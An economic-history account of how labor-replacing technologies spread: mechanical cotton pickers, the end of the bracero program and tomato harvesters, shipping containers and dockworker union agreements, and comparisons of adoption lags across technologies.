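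Two inventors from Memphis patented a picker in September 1850, and Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting* counts more than 1,800 patents for harvesting cotton over the next hundred years. Some of these machines sucked the fiber through hoses. International Harvester tested one in 1922 that resembled a vacuum cleaner, according to Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King Cotton*. A better design used moistened, barbed spindles that turned as they passed through the plant and pulled out the fiber. International Harvester later mounted a spindle picker backward on a Farmall tractor and drove it in reverse. The War Production Board rejected the company's plan for a factory in 1943, so commercial production began only in April 1948.

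Growers needed other changes to make machine picking work. Machine-picked cotton contained more leaves and moisture, so the gins that separated fiber from seed needed new equipment. Breeders developed taller plants whose bolls opened more evenly, and chemists developed sprays that killed weeds or made the leaves drop before harvest. The federal government coordinated much of this research after 1946.

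### How fast cotton growers changed

Machines harvested 8 percent of American cotton in 1950 and 78 percent in 1964, as Clemens, Lewis and Postel report in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (2017). An International Harvester manager put the share at 96 percent for 1969, according to Invention & Technology's *Farmall Tractor*. Heinicke and Grove calculate in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (2008) that the share took 16 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, from 1951 to about 1967.

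The table combines the two economists' regional dates with their earlier estimates of harvesting costs, in cents per pound of fiber at 1960 prices. The cost of hand picking includes recruiting, transport and housing as well as pay.

| Region | Machines passed 10% of harvest | 10–90 lag (years) | Machine and hand cost, 1949 | Machine and hand cost, 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 1951 | 11 | 6.9 and 13.1 | 3.3 and 10.5 |
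| Mississippi Delta states | 1953 | 14 | 9.4 and 11.8 | 5.6 and 7.7 |
| Southeast | 1960 | 9 | 11.1 and 10.7 | 8.0 and 8.5 |

In the Southeast, costs explain the timing well. Hand picking was cheaper there in nine of the twelve years from 1949 to 1960. Machines were cheaper in every year from 1961 to 1964, and growers adopted them quickly.

The slow adoption in the Delta states is harder to explain. Machine picking was cheaper there on average in every year from 1949, yet growers did not use it for 90 percent of the crop until about 1967. Small farms were one reason. *Economics of Mechanical Cotton Harvesting*, a University of California bulletin, drew on interviews with 63 growers who owned a picker in 1949 and found that the machine paid on 100 acres or more, with a yield of at least a bale per acre and a full season's use. Rain also shortened the picking season in the South, where a machine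 could run for only about a quarter as many hours a year as in the West.

But some very large plantations waited too. Lee Wilson and Company, which had 50,000 acres in Arkansas, began machine picking only in the late 1950s, although the Hopson plantation in Mississippi had harvested all its cotton with experimental machines in 1944. Grove and Heinicke think the main reason was that Southern growers needed people to thin and weed the crop by hand until herbicides improved in the late 1950s. Some planters also felt an obligation to their workers and bought machines only to replace those who left.

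### Sharecropping and the delay

Many southern landlords divided their land among sharecroppers, families who worked a plot for a year in return for part of the crop. Whatley (1985), in *A History of Mechanization in the Cotton South*, argues that annual labor contracts discouraged landlords from mechanizing only part of the work.

Suppose a family spends 30 days a year plowing, 50 weeding and 60 picking, and the landlord has to support it all year to be sure of having pickers in the fall. A tractor could do the plowing, but the landlord would still have to support the family, so the big saving would come only when machines could do all three jobs. Whatley argues that when labor became more expensive, landlords created more small tenancies, which were unsuited to machines, instead of investing in labor-saving equipment. This gave inventors less reason to develop such equipment.

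Heinicke and Grove find that southern institutions did little to slow the picker once it was on sale. The Delta states passed 10 percent only two years after the West, while the Southeast took another seven years, although both parts of the South had sharecropping and segregation. This evidence is weaker if the starting point is 20 percent instead of 10, because the two gaps are then about four years each.

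Whatley's argument fits the years before 1948 better, because by the mid-1950s much of the cotton belt had far fewer tenants. Even then, sharecropping can't be the whole explanation for the earlier period. Western growers hired pickers for wages and had a strong incentive to mechanize, but they had no good machine either. The technical problem was hard, and weak demand from the South probably reduced how much companies would spend on solving it.

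### Did machines push workers out?

Mae Bertha Carter, who worked on a cotton farm, recalled that when the mechanical pickers came, "we was told to leave the farm." Planters in the Mississippi Delta told researchers in 1954 that machines had displaced no one on their land.

Economists have disagreed about why hand picking declined. In 1986 Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev attributed 79 percent of the decline to higher wages in other industries, which drew workers away, and 21 percent to cheaper machine harvesting. Donald Holley later used a similar method and put the split at 60 to 40.

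Grove and Heinicke objected that picking rates would have risen if growers had mainly been losing workers to better jobs. In fact, the real rate per 100 pounds fell by 31 percent between 1949 and 1964. (Daily earnings may have fallen less, because yields rose by 81 percent and a picker in a heavier crop could gather more in a day.)

They then estimated how machine costs, outside wages, cotton prices, yields and government programs affected the amount of cotton picked by hand in 12 states. In one version, a 1 percent fall in the cost of machine harvesting reduced hand picking by 1.29 percent. Machine costs fell by 4.04 percent a year, so they account for

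1.29 × 4.04 ≈ 5.2 percent a year,

or 56 percent of the actual decline of 9.3 percent a year.

Grove and Heinicke conclude that machines caused half or more of the decline and outside wages at most 26 percent. The machines' share dropped to 10 percent, however, when they assumed, as Peterson and Kislev had, that yields affected only workers' willingness to pick and not growers' demand for pickers. They reject that assumption with good reason, since a grower with a bigger crop needs more pickers. But outside wages and yields rose together, so their effects are hard to separate in the data.

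Some of the decline came from the Soil Bank, a program that paid farmers to grow less, rather than from machines or better jobs. Growers in the program took 4.9 million acres out of cotton in 1958, equal to 29 percent of the area planted in 1956.

Workers seem to have left first, mostly for better jobs, and machines and acreage cuts then eliminated much of the remaining work in the 1950s. The rural Black population of the South fell by 21 percent between 1940 and 1950, before machines picked much cotton. *Lay Down the Shovel and Hoe* (Jerome 2020) finds that planters in the Mississippi Delta turned to mechanization because these departures had raised their labor costs. The cotton estimates above don't show what happened to the workers, but another of Heinicke's studies attributes at most a quarter of migration in the 1950s to the mechanical picker.

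### The end of the bracero program

To find out whether a shortage of workers makes farmers mechanize, economists look for cases in which workers left for an unrelated reason, such as the Mississippi flood of 1927. Clemens and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu, who found that farmers adopted more advanced technology after workers left flooded areas. But a flood also damages land and equipment, so it changes more than the supply of labor.

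Clemens and colleagues studied a change in immigration law instead. From 1942 to 1964, agreements with Mexico let American employers hire seasonal workers called braceros, usually for six weeks to six months. At its height in the 1950s, the program supplied almost half a million workers a year, nearly all of them to farms. In 1962 the Kennedy administration raised the wage that farmers had to pay braceros, and the Johnson administration ended the program on December 31, 1964. The main purpose of these changes was to raise pay and employment for American farm workers. Only about 180,000 braceros a year were still coming by the end of 1964, so farms lost these workers gradually, not all at once when the program ended.

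No one had compiled national figures on where braceros worked, so the researchers assembled them from government archives. They then compared wages across states:

wage = state effect + quarter effect + γ × (braceros' share of seasonal farm workers in 1955 × after 1964) + error

Here "after 1964" is 0 before the program ended and 1 afterward. If losing braceros raised wages, γ should be positive, because wages would have grown faster in states that had relied more on braceros. In the six states with the highest shares, braceros had made up about a third of seasonal farm workers.

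Clemens and colleagues' model predicts that, without new technology or a change of crops, wages would rise by 12 percent in a state where braceros were 30 percent of these workers. It predicts a rise of 3 percent if farmers could buy more of the equipment they already used. The estimate from actual wages is a fall of about 1 percent, and the margin of error excludes a rise of much more than 2 percent. The researchers get similar results when they date the change to 1962.

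The evidence on jobs is less precise. The estimates show no significant increase in the number of American seasonal workers, but the margin of error for the same state includes a rise of about 22 percent. It excludes the 43 percent rise that replacing every bracero would have required.

Illegal immigration does not seem to explain the result. Mexican records show that almost all the braceros went home in 1964, and U.S. arrests of Mexicans without papers barely rose over the next few years.

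### Why wages did not rise

The researchers' explanation depends on farmers having two ways to grow a crop, with some using a machine and others relying on hand labor. When workers become scarce, more farms switch to the machine, and the remaining workers go to the farms that still pick by hand. Those farms have as many workers per acre as before, so an additional worker is worth no more to them and the wage doesn't need to rise. Where no machine exists, wages can rise only until the crop stops being profitable and farmers plant something else.

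The outcomes for different crops mostly fit this explanation. The last column compares output in states that had relied on braceros with output in other states.

| Crop | Foreign share of seasonal labor, 1964 | Machine available | Output after 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 26% | Yes | Small, brief fall |
| Cotton | 4% | Yes | Small, brief fall |
| Sugar beets | 20% | Yes, but hard to use with older seed | Larger, longer fall |
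| Lettuce | 55% | No | Large, lasting fall |
| Celery | 32% | No | Large, lasting fall |
| Cucumbers | 27% | No | Large, lasting fall |
| Asparagus | 19% | No | Large, lasting fall |
| Strawberries | 14% | No | Large, lasting fall |
| Citrus | 22% | No | Fell after 1962 |

Cotton is weak evidence for the effect of the final ban, since machines already harvested 78 percent of it by 1964. Tomatoes are the most striking case, and harvesting them employed more braceros than any other activity. A machine that roughly doubled the harvest per worker had been available since the late 1950s, but few growers used it.

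At the University of California, Davis, the plant breeder Jack Hanna and the engineer Coby Lorenzen had developed a tomato and a harvester to suit each other. Hanna bred tomatoes that were firm enough to survive rough handling and ripened at nearly the same time, so no one had to judge whether each one was ready to pick. The machine could cut the whole plant and shake off the fruit, while workers riding on it removed the bad tomatoes.

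Californian growers began buying the harvester in large numbers as soon as the bracero program ended, and by the end of the decade they used it for nearly all the tomatoes they grew for canning and sauce. Tomatoes for the fresh market, about a fifth of production, were too delicate for the machine. In Ohio, which had hardly any braceros, machine harvesting did not jump in the same way.

The end of the program almost certainly sped up the change in California, but it is uncertain by how much. Yearly figures exist only for these two states. Suitable tomatoes had also been available for only a few years, so many growers would probably have bought the machine soon anyway.

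### Inventions after 1964

A shortage of workers might also lead engineers to invent new machines. *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San 2021) tested this by searching the text of American patents for the names of 16 crops. The search found 2,563 patents for harvesting and mowing between 1948 and 1985. After 1964, patenting rose sharply for crops that had relied more on foreign workers, compared with crops that had relied on them less, and stayed higher for more than 15 years. The effect was stronger for the tasks that took the most labor.

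The new inventions did not fully compensate farmers for the loss of bracero workers. San finds that land and buildings in counties that had relied on braceros lost value relative to those in other counties in the states that took part in the program. A patented machine may not work well enough to sell.

Labor shortages do not always encourage invention. *Immigration and Invention* finds that after the United States restricted immigration in the 1920s, inventors applied for fewer patents in the cities and industries that lost more low-skilled immigrants. According to San, such differences arise because scarce labor encourages inventions that replace workers but discourages those that make workers more productive. San adds that this could limit automation by AI, because the job losses would lower wages and make further automation less worthwhile.

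### Crops that people still pick

In the mid-2020s, crews still picked most of American growers' fresh strawberries, apples, lettuce and asparagus. Scarce labor alone had not produced a good substitute for them in sixty years, even for lettuce, the crop that had depended most on foreign workers in 1964. Choices' *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* cites 2018 research that found persistent shortages of harvest workers in California. Growers there did not earn enough from an additional worker's picking to pay the wages that would have attracted more people.

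Several companies have tested robots that find ripe fruit with cameras and pick it with soft grippers or suction, but these robots have so far picked only a small part of the harvest. They have to find fruit behind leaves, judge whether it is ripe and detach it without bruising it, quickly enough to cost less than a skilled crew. If a robot misses a fifth of the fruit, the grower still has to send people through the field to pick the rest.

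## Dock work: containers, unions and bargained change

Shipping containers replaced most hand loading on the main ocean routes within about twenty years of their first commercial voyage in 1956. Strong unions won American and British dockworkers income guarantees, severance pay and limits on layoffs. These agreements greatly affected who shared in the savings but seem to have had less effect on how fast containers spread.

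### Loading a ship by hand

A cargo ship in the 1950s might carry sacks of coffee, barrels of oil and crates of machinery in the same hold. The National Research Council's *Case Studies in Maritime Innovation* (1978) describes how trucks and trains brought goods to a shed on the pier, where they waited for the ship. Longshoremen (dockworkers) gathered a load in a sling or on a pallet, and a winch lifted it aboard. In the hold, other men usually put each piece in place by hand and packed timber around it so it couldn't shift at sea.

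The industry loaded and unloaded 0.627 tons of cargo per hour of labor in 1959, according to research cited by MarineLink from the Matson Navigation Company, which ran ships between California and Hawaii. At that rate, 5,000 tons would take 100 men about ten eight-hour days. The ship earned nothing while they worked. A widely quoted estimate puts the cost of loading loose cargo in 1956 at nearly $6 a ton, and on some routes port costs were 60 percent or more of the total cost of transport.

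Steam and electric winches had been lifting cargo for generations, but no machine could stow what a 1932 government study called "heterogeneous commodities in an endless variety of containers". Men did that work in the hold, so a faster winch only left more cargo waiting for them. Holds were also awkward to work in, because ship designers gave the roomy middle of the hull to the engines and crew and put the cargo in spaces with curved walls, pillars and small hatches. The companies that loaded ships usually owned neither the ship nor the pier, so they could do little to improve either.

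On the West Coast, union rules added to the work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966), eight men were customarily assigned to each hatch, and four rested while the other four worked. If goods arrived on a pallet, longshoremen had to set them down on the pier and put them on another pallet before loading them. Ending these rules would have saved many hours, but men would still have had to stow mixed cargo by hand.

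### Boxes, ships and ports

The container removed the variety from dock work. Malcom McLean, who owned a trucking company, began carrying truck trailers on the decks of tankers between New York and Houston in 1956. His company put the cost of loading the first voyage at about 16 cents a ton, though this left out packing the trailers. In 1957–58 it converted six freighters to carry 226 containers each in vertical slots. A crane could lower a box straight into its slot, so nobody had to stow it.

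Containers saved little unless almost everything around them changed. Ships needed wide hatches, trucks needed frames that could carry a loose container, and ports needed large paved areas near highways and railroads. Port Elizabeth, in New Jersey, eventually covered 1,165 acres. Containers also had to be the same size to move easily between companies. An American committee agreed in 1959 on lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet, stopping at 40 because that was the longest trailer every mainland state allowed. McLean's company, later called Sea-Land, and Matson had already bought containers in other sizes and kept them.

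Freight regulation was another obstacle. American regulators oversaw truck, rail and ocean rates under separate laws, and the rates often varied by type of cargo, so a carrier could not easily quote one price for moving a sealed container from door to door. Congress loosened the rules for trucks and railroads in 1980 and for ocean lines in 1984.

Matson began carrying containers in 1958, and Sea-Land started a weekly service to Europe in 1966. After 1966, no shipping line in the American subsidy program ordered another conventional cargo ship. By the late 1970s the world had more than 500 dedicated container ships and about 1.5 million containers. The National Research Council conservatively estimates that cargo-handling productivity rose to thirty times the old rate. But some of the labor had moved elsewhere, because workers still had to pack and unpack the containers.

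Dock employment fell while trade grew. The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Capital & Main and Hansard (1989), the record of debates and written answers in the British Parliament. They cover different groups of workers, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

| Dockworkers | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Under the US West Coast contract | 18,000 (1958) | 13,000 (1973) |
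| Port of New York and New Jersey | 35,000 (1950s) | 3,500 (2010s) |
| Hull, Goole and Grimsby (registered) | 4,470 (1970) | 1,563 (1989) |

### The West Coast agreement of 1960

The West Coast dockworkers' union, the ILWU, decided in the late 1950s to sell its work rules instead of defending them. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers bring in machines, lift larger loads and stop handling cargo twice. The minimum number of men in the hold fell from eight to four, with extra men for cargo that still had to be moved by hand. If the two sides disagreed about the crew size for a new method, employers could use the number they wanted while the dispute went through the grievance procedure.

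In return, employers added $27.5 million over five and a half years to a fund that already held $1.5 million. If new methods reduced longshoremen's work, the fund guaranteed them a minimum weekly income, which the union had set at 35 hours' pay. It did not cover work lost to a decline in trade. The fund also paid for early retirement, and FoundSF's *B Men and Automation* reports that a man who retired at 65 after 25 years could collect $7,900. Only fully registered longshoremen qualified for these benefits, so the "B men", who were next in line for work, were excluded.

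FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* estimates that the agreement saved the industry about $200 million by 1966. If so, employers paid about a seventh of their savings into the fund. Container ships were still uncommon on the West Coast, so smaller crews and larger loads of ordinary cargo must have produced much of the saving. About $13 million left in the fund at the end went to the men as bonuses, and the next contract dropped the weekly guarantee.

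The agreement changed the union's attitude to machines. In 1963 the ILWU pressed employers to mechanize faster, according to a history by Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, cited in Air Freight News (2023). Longshoremen had less reason to object to machines once employers had paid for the right to use them, and the machines could spare workers the heaviest lifting.

The longest dock strike the country had then seen closed West Coast ports for a total of 134 days in 1971–72, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969—July 1975* (1974). The National Research Council overlooked this strike when it wrote in 1978 that the agreement had brought "a lasting peace". By the time of the strike, containers had cut deeply into the available work, and the ILWU wanted its members to pack and unpack them, a job that often went to warehouse workers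 in another union. The settlement guaranteed 36 hours' pay a week to fully registered men and 18 hours to B men, and capped the employers' cost at $5.2 million a year.

### New York's guaranteed income

The East Coast union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), won payments for its members without giving up large crews. A 1960 arbitration award, reprinted in the USMX and ILA's *Master Contract*, required employers to pay 35 cents to $1 a ton on containers packed by other workers away from the pier. These "container royalties" still supplement longshoremen's pay.

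In the mid-1960s New York employers also agreed to guarantee longshoremen an annual income of 1,600 hours' pay, later raised to 2,080, which is full-time work. Mahoney, a federal appeals judge, described the guarantee as a response to the widespread unemployment that came with containers. The plan made up the difference when a longshoreman's wages and government benefits fell short of the guarantee, so its cost rose whenever work declined. The West Coast agreement of 1960, by contrast, allowed for lower benefits if the fund ran short. The 2004–10 agreement between NYSA and the ILA still listed a fund for the New York guarantee.

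Large crews reduced the employers' savings further. The National Academies found that crews in ILA ports were two to three times as large as in most of the world. But large crews did little to make hand loading competitive. If a crane moved 30 containers an hour, a common rate, and each held ten tons, the 21-man crew that New York used in the early 1960s would have handled about 14 tons per hour of labor, more than twenty times Matson's figure for 1959. Cutting the crew to 17, as a mediation board recommended in 1964, would have saved less than a minute of labor per ton.

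### Britain's National Dock Labour Scheme

Before the Second World War, most British dockers had to look for work each day. The National Dock Labour Scheme, which began in 1947, gave registered dockers a minimum wage if they turned up regularly, according to *The case of the London dock-workers*. Boards with equal numbers of employers' and workers' representatives ran the scheme, and a levy on employers paid for it. Registered dockers gained permanent jobs only in 1967, according to the Bristol Radical History Group. By the 1980s, if one firm laid off a registered docker, another had to hire him or he received £25,000, says the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank that opposed the scheme.

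This protected individual dockers but not the number of jobs. In Hull, Goole and Grimsby, the number of registered dockers fell by 65 percent in nineteen years. Many left with severance payments, some of them government-funded. The Spectator (1974) described a "stampede" in which the more skilled and able-bodied men left first, turning a surplus of labor into a shortage.

The scheme also applied only to certain ports, so shipping lines could go elsewhere. From about 1968 until 1970, dockers at Tilbury, near London, refused to handle most containers at a new terminal. Lines instead used Felixstowe, which was outside the scheme and later became the country's largest container port. Ministers blamed the scheme for the decline of older ports, though some of those ports would have lost trade anyway because they lacked deep water or space for containers.

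Parliament abolished the scheme on July 3, 1989, despite a strike. By mid-October, 3,938 of the 9,221 registered dockers had lost their jobs, according to Hansard, and the government had contributed about £20,000 for each of them. In Hansard (1992), a minister reported that the number of dockworkers at these ports had halved and productivity had risen by 50 to 100 percent in some places. The government had an interest in presenting abolition as a success, but such a rapid fall in employment is good evidence that the scheme had kept more men on the docks than employers wanted. Containers had already been common for about twenty years when the scheme ended.

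### How much the unions delayed containers

Dockworkers delayed containers on some routes. Disputes in San Juan held up Sea-Land's service to Puerto Rico for several months. In 1961 the Grace Line converted two ships for trade with Venezuela, but dockworkers there refused to handle the containers. The venture failed, and the National Research Council says this discouraged other American lines.

But shipping companies caused much of the delay themselves. Between 1958 and 1965, subsidized American lines ordered about 130 new cargo ships, and all but one of the 23 designs were conventional. United States Lines changed its plans only after Sea-Land announced its service to Europe, and then had to redesign five ships already under construction.

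A rough comparison of the two American coasts suggests that union consent did not determine how quickly containers spread. The West Coast had a general agreement on new methods from 1960, but McLean had started in New York, and by the late 1970s Port Elizabeth had 22 berths and 19 container cranes. Air Freight News credits the 1960 agreement with helping West Coast ports grow, but it also mentions the boom in trade with Asia, which would have favored them anyway.

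Bargaining probably sped up changes in how crews handled ordinary cargo on the West Coast, where employers needed the union's consent to drop the old rules. For containers, bargaining mostly determined the workers' share of the savings. Farm laborers who broke threshing machines in 1830 won a few years' delay and no compensation. Longshoremen, by contrast, could close a port, and the savings from containers were large enough that employers could pay them and still profit from the change.

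### Automated terminals and the 2024 strike

After containers arrived, people still drove cranes and trucks, and port operators have since begun to automate that work. ILA members struck for three days in October 2024, mainly over pay and automation. Their new contract covers 24,000 workers, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*, and raises the top hourly wage from $39 to $63 by October 2029.

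Until September 2030, the contract bans remotely operated cranes for loading ships, as well as fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". FreightWaves reported that the previous contract, agreed in 2018, already banned full automation.

Much of the dispute was over semi-automated cranes that stack containers in the yard. Dennis Daggett, the union's executive vice president, wrote in December 2024 that these cranes did 95 percent of their work without a person (Recycling Today, 2025). The contract allows employers to install more of them, but it requires a separate operator for each new crane whenever the terminal is serving trucks and a ship at the same time.

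The union can no longer block other new technology just by refusing to agree. The old contract barred semi-automated equipment until both sides agreed on staffing and protections, according to Fortune (2024). Under the new contract, local negotiators have 120 days to agree. A joint committee then has 30 days to settle any remaining disagreements, after which an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The process could take seven months or more, and an employer who breaks the rules can owe $10,000 a day.

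How much harm these limits do depends on whether automation makes terminals more productive, and the evidence is mixed. Nacht and Henry (2022), in a report published by the West Coast employers' association, found that two automated terminals in Southern California had more than doubled the number of containers they processed. According to SupplyChainBrain, a study for the ILWU concluded that automation at two terminals there had eliminated nearly 5 percent of about 13,000 jobs. Both findings could be right, because a terminal can gain cargo while needing fewer people per container. But some of the extra cargo may have come from neighboring terminals, in which case the port as a whole gained less.

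GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, found too little research to draw broad conclusions. Most of the people GAO interviewed thought automation could increase capacity, but two terminal operators said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional machines after several years. The UCLA Labor Center (2023) found little evidence worldwide that large-scale automation had earned back its cost.

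Nine of the ten foreign ports in GAO's review used automated cargo-handling equipment, compared with only four of the ten largest American ports. Port officials partly blamed American labor agreements for the difference. They also pointed out that the foreign ports handled more cargo and moved more of it directly from one ship to another, which is easier to automate. One person GAO interviewed estimated that a port must handle at least 2.5 million twenty-foot containers a year for automation to pay for itself, more than most American ports handle.

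West Coast employers have had a contractual right to automate since 2008, yet CBS News counted only three fully automated terminals in the United States, all in Southern California. Union opposition may have discouraged further automation, but the cost may have too. Some American ports and operators told GAO that recovering the investment could take 10 to 20 years or more, when the equipment would be near the end of its working life.

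## The cases compared: how long, how complete, and why

The power loom, the electric motor and the tractor each took 30 to 35 years from first commercial use to do about half the work in question. The cotton picker and the shipping container took about 15 years or less. Steam engines in British industry took about 60 years from Watt's patent, or about 120 from Newcomen's engine.

In the table, "c." marks an estimate from a fitted curve, a partial count or indirect evidence.

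| Change | First commercial use | Machines did about half | Nearly complete | Employment began to fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in British industry | c. 1711 (Newcomen); Watt's patent 1769 | c. 1830 | c. 1864–71 | No known fall |
| Cotton spinning, Britain | c. 1770 | c. 1785 | c. 1800 | c. 1780–1800 |
| Cotton weaving, Britain | 1803 | c. 1833 | c. 1850 | c. 1831 |
| Threshing, Britain | 1786 | Unknown | 1880s | c. 1850 (all farm labor) |
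| Powered factories, US | Before 1800 | c. 1855 | c. 1900 | Not by 1904 |
| Electric motors in factories, US | c. 1883 | c. 1918 | c. 1928 | c. 1919 (hours, slightly) |
| Tractors, US | 1902 | c. 1934 | c. 1952 | c. 1930 (hours) |
| Cotton picking, US | 1948 | c. 1959 | c. 1967 | 1940s |
| Dock loading, main ocean routes | 1956 | c. 1970 | c. 1980 | 1960s |

"Half" means half of the power for steam, motors and tractors, and half of the output or cargo in the other rows. Motors leveled off at about 85 percent of factory power, so their near-completion date is when they reached 90 percent of that level. The spinning dates are the least certain because nobody counted the hand spinners.

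The short times for the cotton picker and the container partly reflect when companies began to sell them. Inventors had been patenting cotton pickers since 1850, and the one that went on sale in 1948 already worked well. Counting from the first patent, the picker took about 109 years to reach half of the crop. Steam engines, by contrast, were on sale for more than a century while engineers were still improving them. Counting from the first sale makes a machine that was sold while still crude seem slower to spread, even if it took no longer to develop.

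Employment began to fall at different stages of mechanization. The number of handloom weavers and the hours worked on American farms began to fall when machines did somewhat less than half the work. Cotton workers began leaving before a reliable picker was on sale. American factories kept hiring long after engines powered most production, because they sold so many more goods.

### Lags across many technologies

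Grübler measured the 10–90 lag for 265 changes in the United States. The lags averaged 41 years, with a standard deviation of 42, and ranged from a few years to two or three centuries. Manuelli and Seshadri cite this work as finding lags of 15 to 30 years for most innovations, but Grübler says only that this range was the most common. His sample also includes social changes, such as the spread of literacy, and few short-lived fashions, more of which would have lowered the average.

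The next table sets four lags from the earlier sections beside others from Grübler and from studies that Manuelli and Seshadri cite.

| Technology | 10–90 lag (years) |
|---|---|
| Steam power in British industry | 95 |
| Surfaced roads, US | 64 |
| Railway network, US | 55 |
| Steam locomotives | 54 |
| Tractors' share of farm power, US | 32 |
| Canals, US | 31 |
| Electric motors in factories, US | 26 |
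| Diesel locomotives | 25 |
| Cotton pickers, US | 16 |
| Cars replacing horses, US | 12 |
| Catalytic converters in cars, US | 12 |
| Hybrid corn, by region of the US | 4–12 |

Most of the fastest changes replaced something people already bought often. Catalytic converters spread as drivers replaced old cars, and corn farmers needed seed every year. Most of the slowest changes required building a network or happened while engineers were still greatly improving the machine.

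Other studies find shorter lags for industrial equipment. Manuelli and Seshadri cite one that found a 10–90 lag of 15 years for a group of 21 innovations. Stokey's *Technology Diffusion* (2018) summarizes Edwin Mansfield's 1961 study of 12 innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railroads. Half the firms in an industry had adopted an innovation after 0.9 to 15 years, 7.8 on average. But counting firms, as Mansfield did, can make adoption look faster than measuring the work done would.

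### Whether lags have become shorter

Economists have also studied a different lag, the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a particular country. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated that this lag averaged 45 years across 15 technologies and 166 countries.

Few countries recorded when a technology first arrived, so the researchers estimate the date from the shape of its later growth. In simplified form, their equation is

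ln(use) = a + b × t + c × ln(t − τ − D) + error

where t is the year, τ the year of invention and D the lag before arrival. The term a reflects how heavily the country uses the technology, and b is a steady trend. The term with c rises steeply at first and then flattens. If c is 1, it adds about 20 percent a year to use five years after arrival, but only about 2 percent a year after fifty. A sharply bending curve is therefore a sign that the technology arrived recently.

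*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) applied this method to 25 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag was 130 years for spinning machinery invented in 1779, 57 years for the tractor, 14 for the personal computer and 6 for the internet. The method gave plausible and reasonably precise estimates for about two-thirds of the country-technology pairs.

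Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, added mobile networks, electric vehicles, and solar and wind power. They estimate that for each century later a technology was invented, the lag falls by roughly half in advanced economies and by about 70 percent in developing ones. WIPO, the United Nations agency where Fink and colleagues work, described technologies as spreading across borders at "unprecedented pace" when it announced its *World Intellectual Property Report* (2026).

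The decline is probably real, but these figures likely exaggerate it. The 56-year lag for solar power is counted from a laboratory cell in 1954, while the two-year lag for 4G mobile networks is counted from their commercial launch in 2009. The data also end in 2023, which limits how long the measured lags for recent technologies can be. The lag for 4G could not exceed 14 years, and the average would leave out any country 4G had not yet reached. The only technologies in the sample from after 1990 are three generations of mobile network, for which Fink and colleagues measured how many people had coverage, not how many used it.

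A technology can also reach a country quickly but spread slowly once it is there. Comin and Mestieri find that the average country used technologies about half as intensively as Western countries, and that the gap was wider for newer inventions. Grübler doubted that individual technologies spread faster within the United States than they used to, and suggested that change may have sped up because there were more technologies. So there is good evidence that inventions now reach new countries sooner, but much weaker evidence that businesses there take less time to switch to them.

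Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, also find that a technology's growth does not follow a logistic curve when they measure how intensively people use it. Dates from fitted curves, including several in the first table, are therefore approximate.

### How complete the change was

How complete the replacement looks depends heavily on whether we count establishments or output. Hopkins and Bond's *Power Comparative Summary 1870 To 1900* reprints census figures in which only 33 percent of American manufacturing establishments reported using power in 1900. Yet powered establishments made about 94 percent of manufactured goods by value in 1904. The hand workshops were numerous but produced little. According to the US Geological Survey, the 1900 census still included neighborhood hand trades and builders, which later censuses left out.

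Animals supplied far more power than factory engines for much of the nineteenth century. A US Department of Agriculture table lists about 4.3 million horses on farms in 1840. Even if only half of them worked, at 0.8 horsepower each, they had nearly fifty times the power of the steam engines counted in American manufacturing in 1838. Factories had 11.3 million horsepower from all sources in 1900. Farm animals still had 21 million in 1920, but only 3 million by 1960, about 3 percent of the pulling power on farms.

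Factory workers had a good deal of mechanical power before motors spread. Atack and Bateman give 114 horsepower for every 100 production workers in 1869 and 140 in 1889. The 1889 figure equals the power of about 14 people for each worker.

Horsepower totals for the whole economy are more impressive but less useful because, as USGS warned in 1928, they measure capacity rather than use. An undated lecture page, *Technology*, puts the capacity of all American engines, animals and human bodies at under 10 million horsepower in 1850 and over 35 billion more recently. Much of the second figure must come from cars, which stand idle most of the day. Grübler counted about 150 million cars in the 1990s, and at a hypothetical 150 horsepower each they would account for 22.5 billion. USGS calculated its own totals with and without passenger cars.

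The best recent evidence on physical effort comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements Survey*, which sorts American jobs by the lifting, carrying and standing they require.

| Strength required | Share of workers, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Sedentary | 30.3% |
| Light | 33.7% |
| Medium | 29.1% |
| Heavy | 6.2% |
| Very heavy | 0.7% |

Even most of the 6.9 percent in the last two rows do not work as hard as a nineteenth-century laborer did. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Strength levels* counts a job as heavy if it involves lifting 51 to 100 pounds for just a few minutes a day. This is probably why 61 percent of ticket and travel agents, some of whom lift luggage, are classed as having heavy jobs, compared with 25 percent of people who move freight and materials by hand. To produce 75 watts, a worker would have to raise a 50-pound sack one meter every three seconds,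 all day.

People now supply very little of the power used at work, but they still hold, guide and position things in almost every job. More than 99.5 percent of American workers had jobs in 2025 that required gross manipulation, such as gripping and turning things, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *May the (Labor) Force be with You* (2026).

In garment sewing, machines have made the stitches since the 1850s, but in most clothing factories a person still lines up the pieces and guides them under the needle. Cloth stretches, slips and folds, so a machine can't handle it as easily as sheet metal. Much of the work has also moved to countries with low wages, where replacing the worker with a machine would save less. Many fresh fruits and vegetables are still picked by hand for similar reasons.

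### What caused the delays

The most useful evidence comes from cases where the same machine was available under different conditions. British cotton weavers and Ulster linen weavers could use nearly the same power loom, but wages were lower in Ulster, which switched later. Wheat and corn farmers could buy the same early tractor, but it could do more of the work on a wheat farm. Factories near hydroelectric plants gained from electricity before those farther away. By contrast, containers spread on both American coasts, although only the West Coast union had signed a general agreement to accept new methods.

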